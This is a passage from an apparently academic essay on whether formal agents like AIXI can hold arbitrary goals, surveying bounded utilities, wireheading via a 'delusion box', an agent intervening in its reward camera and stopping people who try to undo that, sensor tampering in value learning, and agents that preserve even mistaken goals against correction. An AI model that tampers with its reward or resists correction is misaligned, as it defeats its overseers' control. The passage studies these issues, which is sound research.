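- Its utility could depend on something other than percepts, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. But *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* makes a similar argument for an agent that values the number of happy lives in the universe, whether or not it observes them.
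- Its utility function could be bounded, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest solution.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) had already shown in a simpler setting that expected utility converges for a computable utility function if and only if the function is bounded.

Unbounded utility functions cause problems even without a universal prior. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano considers a series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before, and a lottery that gives nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8 and so on. Replacing each outcome with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up is always an improvement, because the next prize is more than twice as good. But the probabilities of the prizes stay the same, so the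 lottery is better than itself.

Some readers replied that the rule about improving every part of a lottery should not apply to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, or that an agent should consider enormous stakes extremely unlikely. The second reply would require a prior different from AIXI's, which gives less weight to longer programs but not to larger payoffs.

Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition already excludes unbounded utility functions if there are finitely many actions and percepts. Suppose a utility function is unbounded. The first step can go only finitely many ways, so the possible utilities must still be unbounded after at least one of them. The same is true of the second step, and so on. These steps form an infinite history along which the range of possible utilities stays unbounded. Continuity requires that range to shrink to zero, so the function is not continuous.

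### A paperclip goal that works

We could repair the paperclip goal by setting utility to *n*/(*n* + 1,000), where *n* is the number of clips ever made. More clips are still always better, but utility never exceeds 1, so every policy has a finite expected utility.

However, this agent takes fewer risks than one that values every clip equally. A guaranteed thousand clips has a utility of 0.5, and a 50% chance of a million has an expected utility of about 0.4995, so this agent takes the thousand, while the other would take the gamble.

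There may also be no best policy. If the agent can always make more clips by first expanding its factory for another year, then for any policy that eventually starts making clips, there is a better one that starts later. One solution is to add up the clips made at each step and give later steps less weight. This makes the goal continuous, provided the number of clips that count at each step is also capped.

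An agent with either goal is still recognizably a paperclip maximizer and is no closer to caring about people. The same restrictions apply to benevolent goals, since a universal agent can't maximize an unlimited number of happy lives either. An inevitabilist would need a restriction that excludes paperclips but allows happiness, and boundedness and continuity don't do that.

### Self-referential, intractable and contradictory goals

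Armstrong writes that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false", and he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. The reference can be direct, as in wanting to be much less efficient, or indirect, as in wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. An agent with either goal would not stay intelligent for long, and the same is true of Bostrom's mind that wants to be stupid. A stranger example is wanting to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being one could become. A Gödel statement is a true statement that a particular reasoning system cannot prove, so this goal becomes harder to reach as the agent improves.

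AIXI's utility function covers only its actions and percepts, so it cannot depend on the computation that chooses those actions. AIXI could therefore value behaving foolishly, but not being less intelligent.

Armstrong also excludes goals that are too complex, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time. The equation has no such limit. Suppose an agent scores 2^(−t) for correctly stating at step *t* whether the *t*-th computer program ever halts. This goal is bounded and continuous, so an optimal policy exists by Wyeth and Hutter's result. But no real machine could follow that policy or calculate the agent's score, because no program can solve the halting problem.

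A designer can also put intractable and contradictory goals into the equation, provided the agent's percepts contain the relevant information. Besides the hash of the universe's quantum state, Yudkowsky's Arbital entry gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which people could not do even if aliens paid them. But if utility is 1 when the number of apples is both even and odd and 0 otherwise, every history gets 0, so the goal gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another.

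Armstrong thinks an agent can have a logically impossible goal. His example is the goal of disproving modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer *B* from *A* and "if *A*, then *B*", within classical logic. An intelligent agent would soon realize that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. The two views seem compatible, because an agent that isn't sure whether its goal is impossible has something to work on, whereas one that knows it is impossible has nothing to plan.

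Finally, Yudkowsky excludes goals that specify the agent's reasons as well as its results, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. A utility function on histories can't express such a goal, because two agents with different reasons can produce the same history.

| Restriction | Source | Example of an excluded goal |
|---|---|---|
| The distant future must matter less and less | Wyeth and Hutter | Get 1 − 1/t for first acting at step *t* |
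| Utility must be bounded | de Blanc | Make more paperclips without limit |
| The goal must not refer to the agent's own intelligence | Armstrong | Become much less efficient |
| The agent must be able to check its goal | Armstrong | Satisfy a description that takes twenty years to check |
| The goal must be tractable | Arbital | Make the hash of the universe's quantum state zero |
| The goal must be consistent | Arbital | Make the number of apples both even and odd |
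| The goal must concern results, not reasons | Arbital | Make paperclips for a final reason other than valuing them |

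## Whether a reward maximizer can have goals about the external world

Wyeth and Hutter's theory allows many utility functions, but all are functions of the agent's own actions and percepts. Most goals discussed under the orthogonality thesis concern the external world, such as how many paperclips or diamonds exist. An agent that wants to perceive diamonds may behave very differently from one that wants diamonds to exist, and Armstrong revised his argument for the thesis after a reader pointed this out.

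In a draft he posted online in 2012, Armstrong wrote that AIXI and its computable relatives "work for whatever utility function is plugged into them", which made the thesis look trivially true for agents with unlimited resources. A commenter replied that this was false because AIXI, as Hutter defined it, maximizes a reward that arrives through its senses. Someone could adapt it to maximize another function of its sense data. But its hypotheses can describe the world in any terms, so giving it a ready-made utility function over the future of its environment would require rewriting much of the design. The commenter described AIXI as the best maximizer of functions of sense data, for an agent that has unlimited computing power and a halting oracle, stands outside a computable environment, and starts with the right prior.

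Armstrong told the commenter he would see what he could rescue. He makes a weaker claim in the published version of his paper. There he pairs each "measurable" goal with a reward signal, which the agent receives for reaching the states of the world preferred under that goal, and he says that AIXI-type methods work for any reward signal. In a footnote, he acknowledges that measuring a goal raises the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how the symbols in a program come to refer to things in the world, but he sets it aside.

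The new wording is more accurate about AIXI but leaves a gap in the argument for the thesis. An agent that earns reward by making diamonds still wants only the reward, and it will stop making diamonds if it finds an easier way to get it. Another commenter on Armstrong's draft argued that the theoretical version of the thesis is not trivially true for this reason. Until the grounding problem is solved, we can't be sure that any given design won't manipulate its own inputs.

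### Real diamonds and perfect fakes

Suppose an agent can order one stone from a mine or five from a workshop for the same price. The agent will never have an instrument that can tell any of the stones apart. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the mine selling diamonds and the workshop selling fakes, and 0.1 to both selling diamonds.

| Supplier | Diamond-like stones received | Expected number of diamonds |
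|---|---|---|
| Mine | 1 | 1 |
| Workshop | 5 | 0.5 |

An agent that values the sight of diamonds orders from the workshop, but one that values the diamonds themselves orders from the mine, even though it will never see evidence that it chose well.

No function of the percepts can distinguish a diamond from a perfect fake. A function of the whole history can also depend on the agent's order, but it still assigns the same number to two worlds in which the agent places the same order and sees the same stones, even if only one of those worlds contains diamonds.

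For the purpose of choosing actions, this matters less than it seems to. Let D be the number of diamonds. Then for any policy π,

E[D | π] = Σ P(*h* | π) · E[D | *h*], summed over complete histories *h*.

The right-hand side is the expected value of a utility function on histories. That function gives the expected number of diamonds given everything the agent has done and seen. Here it assigns 1 to ordering from the mine and 0.5 to ordering from the workshop. An agent that maximizes this function makes the same choices as an agent that wants diamonds.

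Working out these numbers is difficult because it takes a theory of which stones are diamonds. A commenter on *The problem with AIXI* says that a utility function defined on sense data is either wrong or has "a second induction system hidden inside it". The commenter would define utility on a model of the world instead, which leaves the hard problem of saying what we want.

AIXI already has an induction system, its mixture of programs, so we could try to count the diamonds in the world that each program describes. But the programs can represent the world in different ways. In one that simulates atoms, we could look for carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Another might compute the values of fields at each point in space and have no variables for atoms. A third might store only what a camera would show from each angle. To define the goal in advance, we would need a rule that finds the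 diamonds in every possible program, including those based on physics nobody has thought of.

The example also shows a problem with the weights. The two hypotheses about the workshop predict the same percepts, so no observation will ever change their relative probabilities. Under the universal prior, those probabilities depend on the choice of universal machine. That choice matters little for prediction, but two diamond maximizers with different machines could disagree about the workshop forever.

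### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents that can change what they perceive. They added a "delusion box" to the environment. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a small program for the box. The box runs that program on each observation from the environment, and the agent receives only the output. The program could, for example, replace every observation with a picture of a diamond and a reward of 1.

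Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* describes their conclusions for four kinds of agent that differ only in what they value and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes |
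| Knowledge-seeking | Histories that it considered improbable | Not consistently |

The argument for the reinforcement-learning agent compares two plans, using the box and ignoring it. Suppose the box can supply a reward of 1 at every step, and in a world with a box the agent would average 0.6 without using it. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P per step, while ignoring it is worth at most 0.6P + (1 − P), assuming the full reward of 1 in any world without a box. Using the box is better once P exceeds about 0.71, and an agent that explores can become almost certain that the box exists.

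The goal-seeking agent uses the box to produce the observation that counts as success. The prediction-seeking agent can use the box to make its observations constant and so perfectly predictable. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from constant observations, so it has to observe the real environment to find things it couldn't predict.

Ring and Orseau write these arguments formally, but Hibbard points out that they are not complete proofs. The arguments do not rely on AIXI's prior, so they are more general than they may appear. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) concludes that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks" because it eventually takes over its own reward. Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after an experiment in which rats neglected to eat because they could stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire.

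The knowledge-seeking agent has the same powers of prediction and planning as the other agents but does not end up deluding itself, so capability alone does not make self-delusion inevitable. However, its goal is very specialized, and it doesn't show how to build an agent that makes diamonds.

### Testing what the reward depends on

Ring and Orseau assume that the environment contains a delusion box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that an advanced agent would find something similar in the real world.

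In one thought experiment, a box has a screen that shows a number between 0 and 1, according to how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses about what the reward is: the number on the screen (the "distal" hypothesis) or the number the camera sees (the "proximal" hypothesis). The agent can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward matches the card rather than the screen, the agent has a reason to keep the card there and to stop anyone from removing it.

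The argument has several assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the distal hypothesis.
- The test costs little.
- An agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably find some way to intervene in its reward.
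- It can outmanoeuvre weaker agents who try to stop it. Only the more alarming conclusions, about conflict with people, need this.

The assumption about bias seems the most open to dispute, but a moderate bias would make little difference to AIXI. Suppose the proximal program is 10 bits longer than the distal one, so AIXI gives it a probability of about 0.001. If the agent has a million steps left and averages a reward of 0.6, and the card would raise this to 1, then the test has an expected benefit of about 0.001 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 400 units of reward, and the agent loses at most about one step's reward by running it. A designer could prevent the test with a much larger bias, but would first have to identify which programs are distal, which is as hard as finding the diamonds in every program.

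Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument applies to agents that learn from experience what their reward depends on. It gives a strong reason not to expect reward to produce a diamond maximizer, but it does not show that a diamond maximizer is impossible, because someone could design an agent without a reward signal.

### Judging the future by a fixed utility function

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes "observation-utility maximizers", agents with a utility function over their own history of actions and observations. They evaluate every possible future with their current utility function. Such an agent gains nothing by rewiring the device that used to deliver its reward if its utility function doesn't depend on that device.

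This protects the agent from corrupting its reward but not from corrupting its senses. A utility function that counts sightings of diamonds gives a high score to a history full of fake sightings, and an agent with this function resembles Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which uses the delusion box. A utility function that gives the expected number of diamonds would avoid the problem, because a history in which the agent programs the box to display diamonds is poor evidence of real ones. Dewey's framework allows such a function, but someone would still have to write it.

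### Utility functions on a learned model

Hibbard describes an agent that first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the model's internal states. He compares this to how he cares about his dogs' happiness. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film changes what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs.

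The agent keeps the single model *q* that best explains its history *h*, taking into account both how simple *q* is and how probable it makes *h*. The model is a stochastic program, so many sequences of internal states *z* may be compatible with the same history. The utility of a history is the average over these:

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*_q(*h*, *z*), summed over *z*.

This is the expected number of diamonds again, with a particular model supplying the probabilities.

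Hibbard shows how this works in a toy world with three switches. The first switch follows a pattern that depends on the other two, but takes the opposite value 1% of the time. The second copies the first one step later, and the third copies the second. The agent normally sees the first and third switches, but it can also overwrite what it sees with values it chooses. It gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the second switch, which it never sees.

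An agent that keeps watching the first switch always knows the second switch's value, because it equals the first switch's value one step earlier. If the agent overwrites its view of the first switch, it has to rely on the pattern for its next guess, which is right only 99% of the time. Its guesses get worse the longer it goes without seeing the switch. The agent therefore doesn't tamper with its senses, because it needs accurate information to get what it wants.

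This result depends on the world being unpredictable. As Hibbard notes, an agent in a deterministic world no longer needs to observe anything once it has an accurate model. It would then be indifferent to the delusion box. This indifference seems harmless to the goal, because the agent would still be acting on the real switches and would have nothing to gain from the box.

A more serious limitation is that the designer must specify the goal without knowing in advance what the learned model will look like. The utility function therefore starts from a specification, which an algorithm then matches to some part of the model. In the toy world, the specification is "the variable that the agent does not observe", which works because there is exactly one such variable. Hibbard suggests that designers could specify real things with text, images, sounds or mathematical descriptions, and he assumes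 that a matching algorithm exists. If the specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking.

An image of a diamond would match a perfect fake as well as a real diamond, so the problem of fakes returns when the agent has to interpret its goal. A chemical description would work better if the model has variables for atoms. Hibbard accepts that his approach cannot work in arbitrary environments, or when the designer knows nothing about the environment. He expects it to work for machines that people build to act in the physical world, though he demonstrates it only by examples. His agent is therefore limited to worlds its designer already knows a good deal about, so it is not a universal agent with a goal about diamonds.

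### Utility functions on programs

Anja Heinisch and Alex Mennen tried to keep AIXI's full mixture of hypotheses. Heinisch's first version assigned a single utility to the whole history. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that this agent can still optimize only what it perceives, and that it would hack its input channel if it got the chance. Mennen's version applies the utility function to the program for the environment and the agent's actions.

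If D(*q*, *a*) is a number between 0 and 1 that says how well things go for diamonds in the world of program *q* when the agent performs the actions *a*, the value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) · D(*q*, actions of π in *q*), summed over programs *q*.

This defines an agent if its life has a fixed length, because there are then finitely many policies, each with a value of at most 1. The function D can be anything, so there is one such agent for every way of assigning values to programs. The agent has no reason to use a delusion box unless D assigns higher values to worlds in which it uses one.

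Heinisch returned to the problem in *Save the princess*, where a commenter raised an objection that applies to any proposal of this kind. The agent applies its utility function to approximations of the environment, never to its true state. These approximations have high weights because they predict percepts well, but a model that predicts percepts well may be a poor guide to utility. The commenter added that a designer could assume utility changes little when the model is slightly wrong, but that this assumes away the difficult part.

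For example, suppose one program simulates every atom in a stone and another stores only how the stone looks and feels. They make the same predictions, but the second is 20 bits shorter, so it has about a million times as much weight. If D finds no diamonds in the second program, the agent will act almost as though the stone didn't matter. We could define D to count the second program's stone as a diamond, but then D would also have to classify the other appearances in that program, and nothing in the program determines which of them are diamonds.

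### When the description of the world changes

A less ambitious approach is to start with an agent whose model does contain diamonds and work out what should happen when it adopts a better model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "ontology" to mean the states and objects in an agent's model. An agent faces an ontological crisis if it replaces its ontology and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. A person who wanted to please the gods and then stopped believing in them would be in a similar position.

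De Blanc's method searches for a probabilistic mapping between the states of two finite models that makes the models' responses to the agent's actions match as closely as possible. Each state of the new model then gets the average utility of the old states that correspond to it. If the old model distinguishes diamond from glass and the new one describes arrangements of atoms, a scratch test would help to match them, because diamond scratches glass in the old model and a certain lattice of carbon scratches a certain jumble of silicon and oxygen in the new one.

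The method uses only differences in behaviour, so if two states of the old model behave identically and the agent values only one of them, the translation does not reliably show which new state should be assigned that value. The method also needs an original model in which the goal was well defined, which AIXI never has because it begins with all computable hypotheses at once.

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) gives all hypotheses a common vocabulary. Its hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, without a privileged place for the agent, and they combine beliefs about physics with beliefs about what programs output. A mathematical rule determines which computations a given universe is running. The agent's utility depends on those computations and their results, so it has the same meaning whether the universe is made of atoms or fields. Kosoy also intended the theory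 for agents that are part of the world they model.

This works for goals about minds, if minds are computations, but less well for goals about diamonds, because a diamond is not obviously a computation. We could define a diamond as anything that runs the dynamics of a carbon lattice, but then a detailed simulation of a diamond would presumably count as one, and the agent might prefer to build computers. The theory also limits the agent's goals through a monotonicity condition, under which the agent can't regard running an additional computation as bad in itself. The agent could therefore want happy minds to exist, but it could not straightforwardly want suffering minds not to exist.

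### Learning the goal from reward

Dewey also proposed "value learning", in which the agent is uncertain about its utility function and learns about it from evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a value learner that treats its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function on states of the world, and tries to maximize that function instead of the reward.

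This is not enough to prevent wireheading, because an agent can tamper with evidence too. In one example, an agent that plays chess can reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to a candidate utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to another under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. Suppose the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second function is consistent with losing and getting a reward of 1, so the agent becomes certain that it was supposed to lose.

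Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent's actions. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to, the probability it assigns to observing each reward matches the probability implied by its beliefs about the utility function. Those beliefs imply that losing should bring a reward of 1 with probability 1/3. If the agent rigged the sensor, losing would bring a reward of 1 for certain, so the agent is not allowed to rig it.

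| Plan | Value without the restriction | Value with the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a neutral position | 0 | 0 |
| Lose with an honest sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose and fix the sensor at 1 | 1 | Not allowed |

The unrestricted agent provably values actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does. The restricted agent values each action by the expected utility of the resulting state, given its current beliefs about the utility function, so it has no incentive to tamper. It can still learn, because the restriction applies only to the evidence it expects, and the evidence it receives can still change its beliefs. For example, deciding to look in the fridge should not change your opinion about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

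Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions and 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The ordinary reward maximizer always chose a sensor setting that reported the maximum reward. Under most parameter values, the restriction left the other agent only the states in which the sensor was accurate.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and extending it to repeated actions and rewards was an open problem. It also requires the agent's beliefs about rewards and about utility functions to agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest ensuring this with a few states in which the designer knows the sensor is accurate. Even then, some candidate utility functions may directly assign higher utility to states with a tampered sensor.

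The main limitation for the diamond problem is the list of candidates. Each candidate is a function on states, so someone must already have chosen how to describe states, and the agent can learn to want diamonds only if one of the candidates is about diamonds. Everitt and Hutter list identifying ontologies among the problems they have not shown their agent to solve.

### One suitable design for each goal

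Yudkowsky replies that some other design may want diamonds even if AIXI cannot, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires. AIXI's failure is also not evidence for inevitabilism, because diamonds and human happiness are both features of the outside world, and AIXI has no more difficulty with diamonds than with happiness.

But the reply also means that a proof by construction can't rely on one formula that works for every goal, which would have let a single argument cover them all. A defender instead needs to present a design for an agent that can want diamonds.

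In simple worlds, we can define an agent whose goal is about the external world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, and a "glider" is a small pattern that travels across it. Suppose an agent knows the rules and how its sensors and actions connect to certain cells, but not how the rest of the grid started out. It could assign a probability to every possible starting pattern, update on what it observes, and maximize the expected number of gliders, seen or unseen. Such worlds can be very complicated, since patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, but "glider" means the same thing in all of them because every hypothesis describes the same kind of grid. The agent would gain nothing by faking its sensor readings unless doing so also produced gliders.

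The same method would give us a diamond maximizer for a universe whose fundamental laws we knew, as long as we could define carbon in terms of those laws. The agent would no longer be universal, because it would assign no probability to other kinds of physics. But the thesis doesn't require universality, and an agent that considered every possible arrangement of matter under the true laws could still be extremely capable in our universe. If the laws we gave it were wrong, it would face one of de Blanc's ontological crises or fail to understand its evidence at all.

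The existence argument for Mennen's version is the best available result for an agent that must also discover what the world is made of. If there is always a fact about how many diamonds a program's world contains, then some function D assigns the right number of diamonds to every program, and the corresponding agent exists in the mathematical sense. But nobody can write D down, so a reader can no longer inspect the part of the formula that contains the goal. This loses much of the advantage that explicit designs had over arguments from the number of possible minds.

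Armstrong offers an argument that does not need a formal definition. He imagines a human-level AI that already has the goal, connected to an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. The AI proposes possible actions, the Oracle predicts their results, and the AI picks the action with the best result. The AI's own concept of a diamond takes the place of D. This is a plausible way to get a very capable agent that pursues diamonds, but the Oracle would have to describe its predictions in terms the AI understands, and the AI might choose a future that only sounds full of diamonds in the Oracle's description.

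The argument also assumes that a human-level mind can want diamonds themselves, and people provide some evidence for this. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference between reward maximizers and utility maximizers with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user the most pleasant delusions but cut off all contact with reality. A reward maximizer would enter the machine, but many people say they would not. Similarly, a jeweller who learns that a stone is fake is usually disappointed even if it looks real. So some fairly intelligent agents seem to have goals about the external world, although nobody knows how to write down the part of them that identifies diamonds or how to replace it with something else.

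## Agents that can modify themselves and belong to the world they model

The exhaustive planner and AIXI act on their worlds from outside, and nothing they do can rewrite their goals. A person, by contrast, is part of the world they plan about, and their goals can change. Yudkowsky concedes on Arbital that an inevitabilist could therefore accept the simple formulas defining these idealized agents and still hold that agents able to examine and rewrite themselves must all end up with one particular utility function, and that such agents have a strong advantage over others.

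A defender of the orthogonality thesis needs examples of agents that could change their goals but don't, and of agents that include themselves in their model of the world.

### Gandhi's pill

Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and expects that he would kill some of them after taking it. Häggström applied the same reasoning to a paperclip maximizer in his reply to Müller and Cannon. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect its goals.

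The argument assumes that Gandhi judges the killings by the values he has now. If he cared only about how satisfied he would feel afterwards, he might take a pill that made him delighted with everything. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out how much depends on this assumption.

In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other sets the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any available change at any time, which deliberately exaggerates the powers of a real machine. Everitt and colleagues then compare three ways of valuing an action *a* after a history *h*:

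```
Hedonistic:  Q(h, a) = E[ u_next(h') + γ · V(h', π) ]
Ignorant:    Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h')  + γ · V(h', π) ]
Realistic:   Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h')  + γ · V(h', π_next) ]
```

Here *h'* is the history after the action and the next percept, V is the value of everything that follows, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent has utility function u_now and policy π before the action, and u_next and π_next after it. The ignorant and realistic agents also use u_now to judge all later steps.

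Suppose an agent gets a utility of 0.6 at every step from making clips, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. It can switch to a utility function that always returns 1. It would then have no reason to make clips, so we assume it stops at the next step.

| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
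| Hedonistic | Future | Present | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent switches utility functions because its future self will be perfectly satisfied. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't predict that a new utility function would change its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on the assumption that their actions can't affect them, such as AIXI, are typically ignorant in this sense. The realistic agent predicts that it would stop making clips, so it keeps its goal.

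Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent, which judges outcomes by its future utility function, can always get the maximum value by switching to a new utility function, whatever its original goal. This gives the inevitabilist a case of convergence, though not one that leads to morality. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function. Other agents need not converge in this way, because they need not judge outcomes by their future utility functions.

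### The theorem about realistic agents

The main theorem assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the next percept depend on which self-modifications it has made. If the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic measure, then every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act worse than the original after some possible percept. That percept has a positive probability, so adopting the policy lowers the expected value of the present action. An optimal agent therefore chooses a different action, and the same argument applies to its successor at the next step. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that are no worse by its original standard. The guarantee covers only situations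 the agent actually reaches.

Hibbard reached a similar conclusion earlier in *Model-based Utility Functions*, but his agent modified itself only when that brought a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues let their agent break ties arbitrarily, so their result covers every optimal policy.

A supporting theorem in the same paper matters just as much for the orthogonality thesis. It shows that for every utility function that ignores self-modification, some optimal policy never modifies itself. The theorem covers discounted sums of a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, which may depend on the agent's ordinary actions and percepts. An agent whose utility function counts paperclips, staples or cured patients can therefore be optimal without ever using its power to adopt any other goal.

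Everitt and colleagues call part of this nearly tautological, since an agent that maximizes its original utility function will score well on it. This seems right, but the result still refutes the claim that the mere ability to rewrite one's goal leads to a particular goal. It also applies to mistaken goals, so if a designer writes the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist having it corrected.

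The model assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, whereas a real machine would have to find out. It also assumes that nothing in the environment can alter the agent. The theorem doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its percepts, as some agents do with the delusion box.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that rewrites itself thoroughly is in effect building a successor. Researchers call agents "tiling" if they approve successors with the same goal, which approve further such successors, like repeating tiles. The realistic agent can tile because it knows how each successor would behave, but an agent built in practice would have to reason about a successor that may be more intelligent than itself.

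Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action won't destroy any paperclips. It considers building a faster agent that follows the same rule. It can't check all its successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, the agent has to prove that everything provable from its own axioms is true.

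Löb's theorem prevents a consistent agent from proving its own reliability in every case. The theorem, as stated in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), is that if a system at least as strong as standard arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X. A system that could prove its own reliability in every case, including where X is "0 = 1", would therefore prove that 0 = 1. An agent can avoid the problem by building a successor with weaker axioms, but a long line of such successors would lose reasoning power at every step.

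*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways around this problem. Each gives an endless chain of agents in which every agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a fixed level. The problem also affects agents that don't rely on proofs of safety. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own reasoning, and offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

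Löb's theorem makes self-trust hard, but no harder for agents with bad goals than for agents with good ones. An agent that must prove its actions won't harm people needs the same guarantee about its successor, and the theorem obstructs that proof just as it does for an agent that maximizes paperclips.

It is less clear how far the work on proofs applies to utility maximizers. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 study of such chains do not maximize utility. It adds that an agent's proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

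Yudkowsky reports on Arbital that by early 2017 the latest designs were fully reflective, kept their preferences stable and could be uncertain about logic. Their running time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If a proposition of size *n* took exactly 2^(2^*n*) steps, one of size 10 would take a number of steps with 309 digits. Yudkowsky adds that all these designs leave the choice of utility function free, and that the work contains no hint that orthogonality is false.

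If the entry is accurate, it answers the claim that reflection alone forces a goal on an agent. An inevitabilist would have to argue instead that the designs can become efficient only for certain goals. However, the entry summarizes the designs without giving their formulas, so readers cannot check where the goal enters, as they could with AIXI's. The summary also comes from a defender of the thesis who took part in the research.

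### Why AIXI cannot be one of its own hypotheses

When two copies of AIXI play a repeated game, each is part of the other's environment. AIXI's hypotheses include only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI's choices in that way. Neither copy therefore has a correct hypothesis about its environment, and the usual guarantee that AIXI's predictions become accurate doesn't apply.

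Adding the missing hypothesis does not solve the problem. If we add a description of the second agent to the first agent's list, the first agent's beliefs change, and its behaviour may change too. The second agent's list now lacks a correct description of the first. Updating that list may change the second agent's behaviour, and so on. We need a list that already includes correct descriptions of the agents that use it.

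A reflective oracle, the device that Kim and Lee used for AIQI, makes such a list possible. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than *p*?", even if the machine consults the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* explains that algorithms can then use the oracle to predict their own behaviour, which would normally lead to a contradiction.

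Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the machine outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. The oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold in the question, which here is one half. If it answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle answering at random. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that consistent answers exist for all such machines at once.

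### Agents inside their own hypotheses

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) uses reflective oracles to define embedded agents, which are part of the environment they reason about. Whereas AIXI's hypotheses predict only its percepts, an embedded agent's hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate both its percepts and its actions. The agent is therefore uncertain about what kind of agent it is, and learns about itself as it learns about everything else.

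Meulemans and colleagues prove that a machine with a reflective oracle can run an embedded version of AIXI. They also prove that if one or more of these agents interact with an environment that such a machine can run, the resulting universe is one of the hypotheses the agents consider, so their predictions about themselves and each other become accurate.

The agent evaluates each action by the reward it expects given that it takes that action, which can lead it to cooperate with a copy of itself. Suppose two copies each get a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Defecting gives a copy a higher reward whatever the other does. But an agent that is nearly certain its partner will make the same choice expects about 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The agent still values only its own reward and would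 defect against a partner whose choice it considered independent of its own, so its cooperation is not a sign that self-knowledge leads to kindness.

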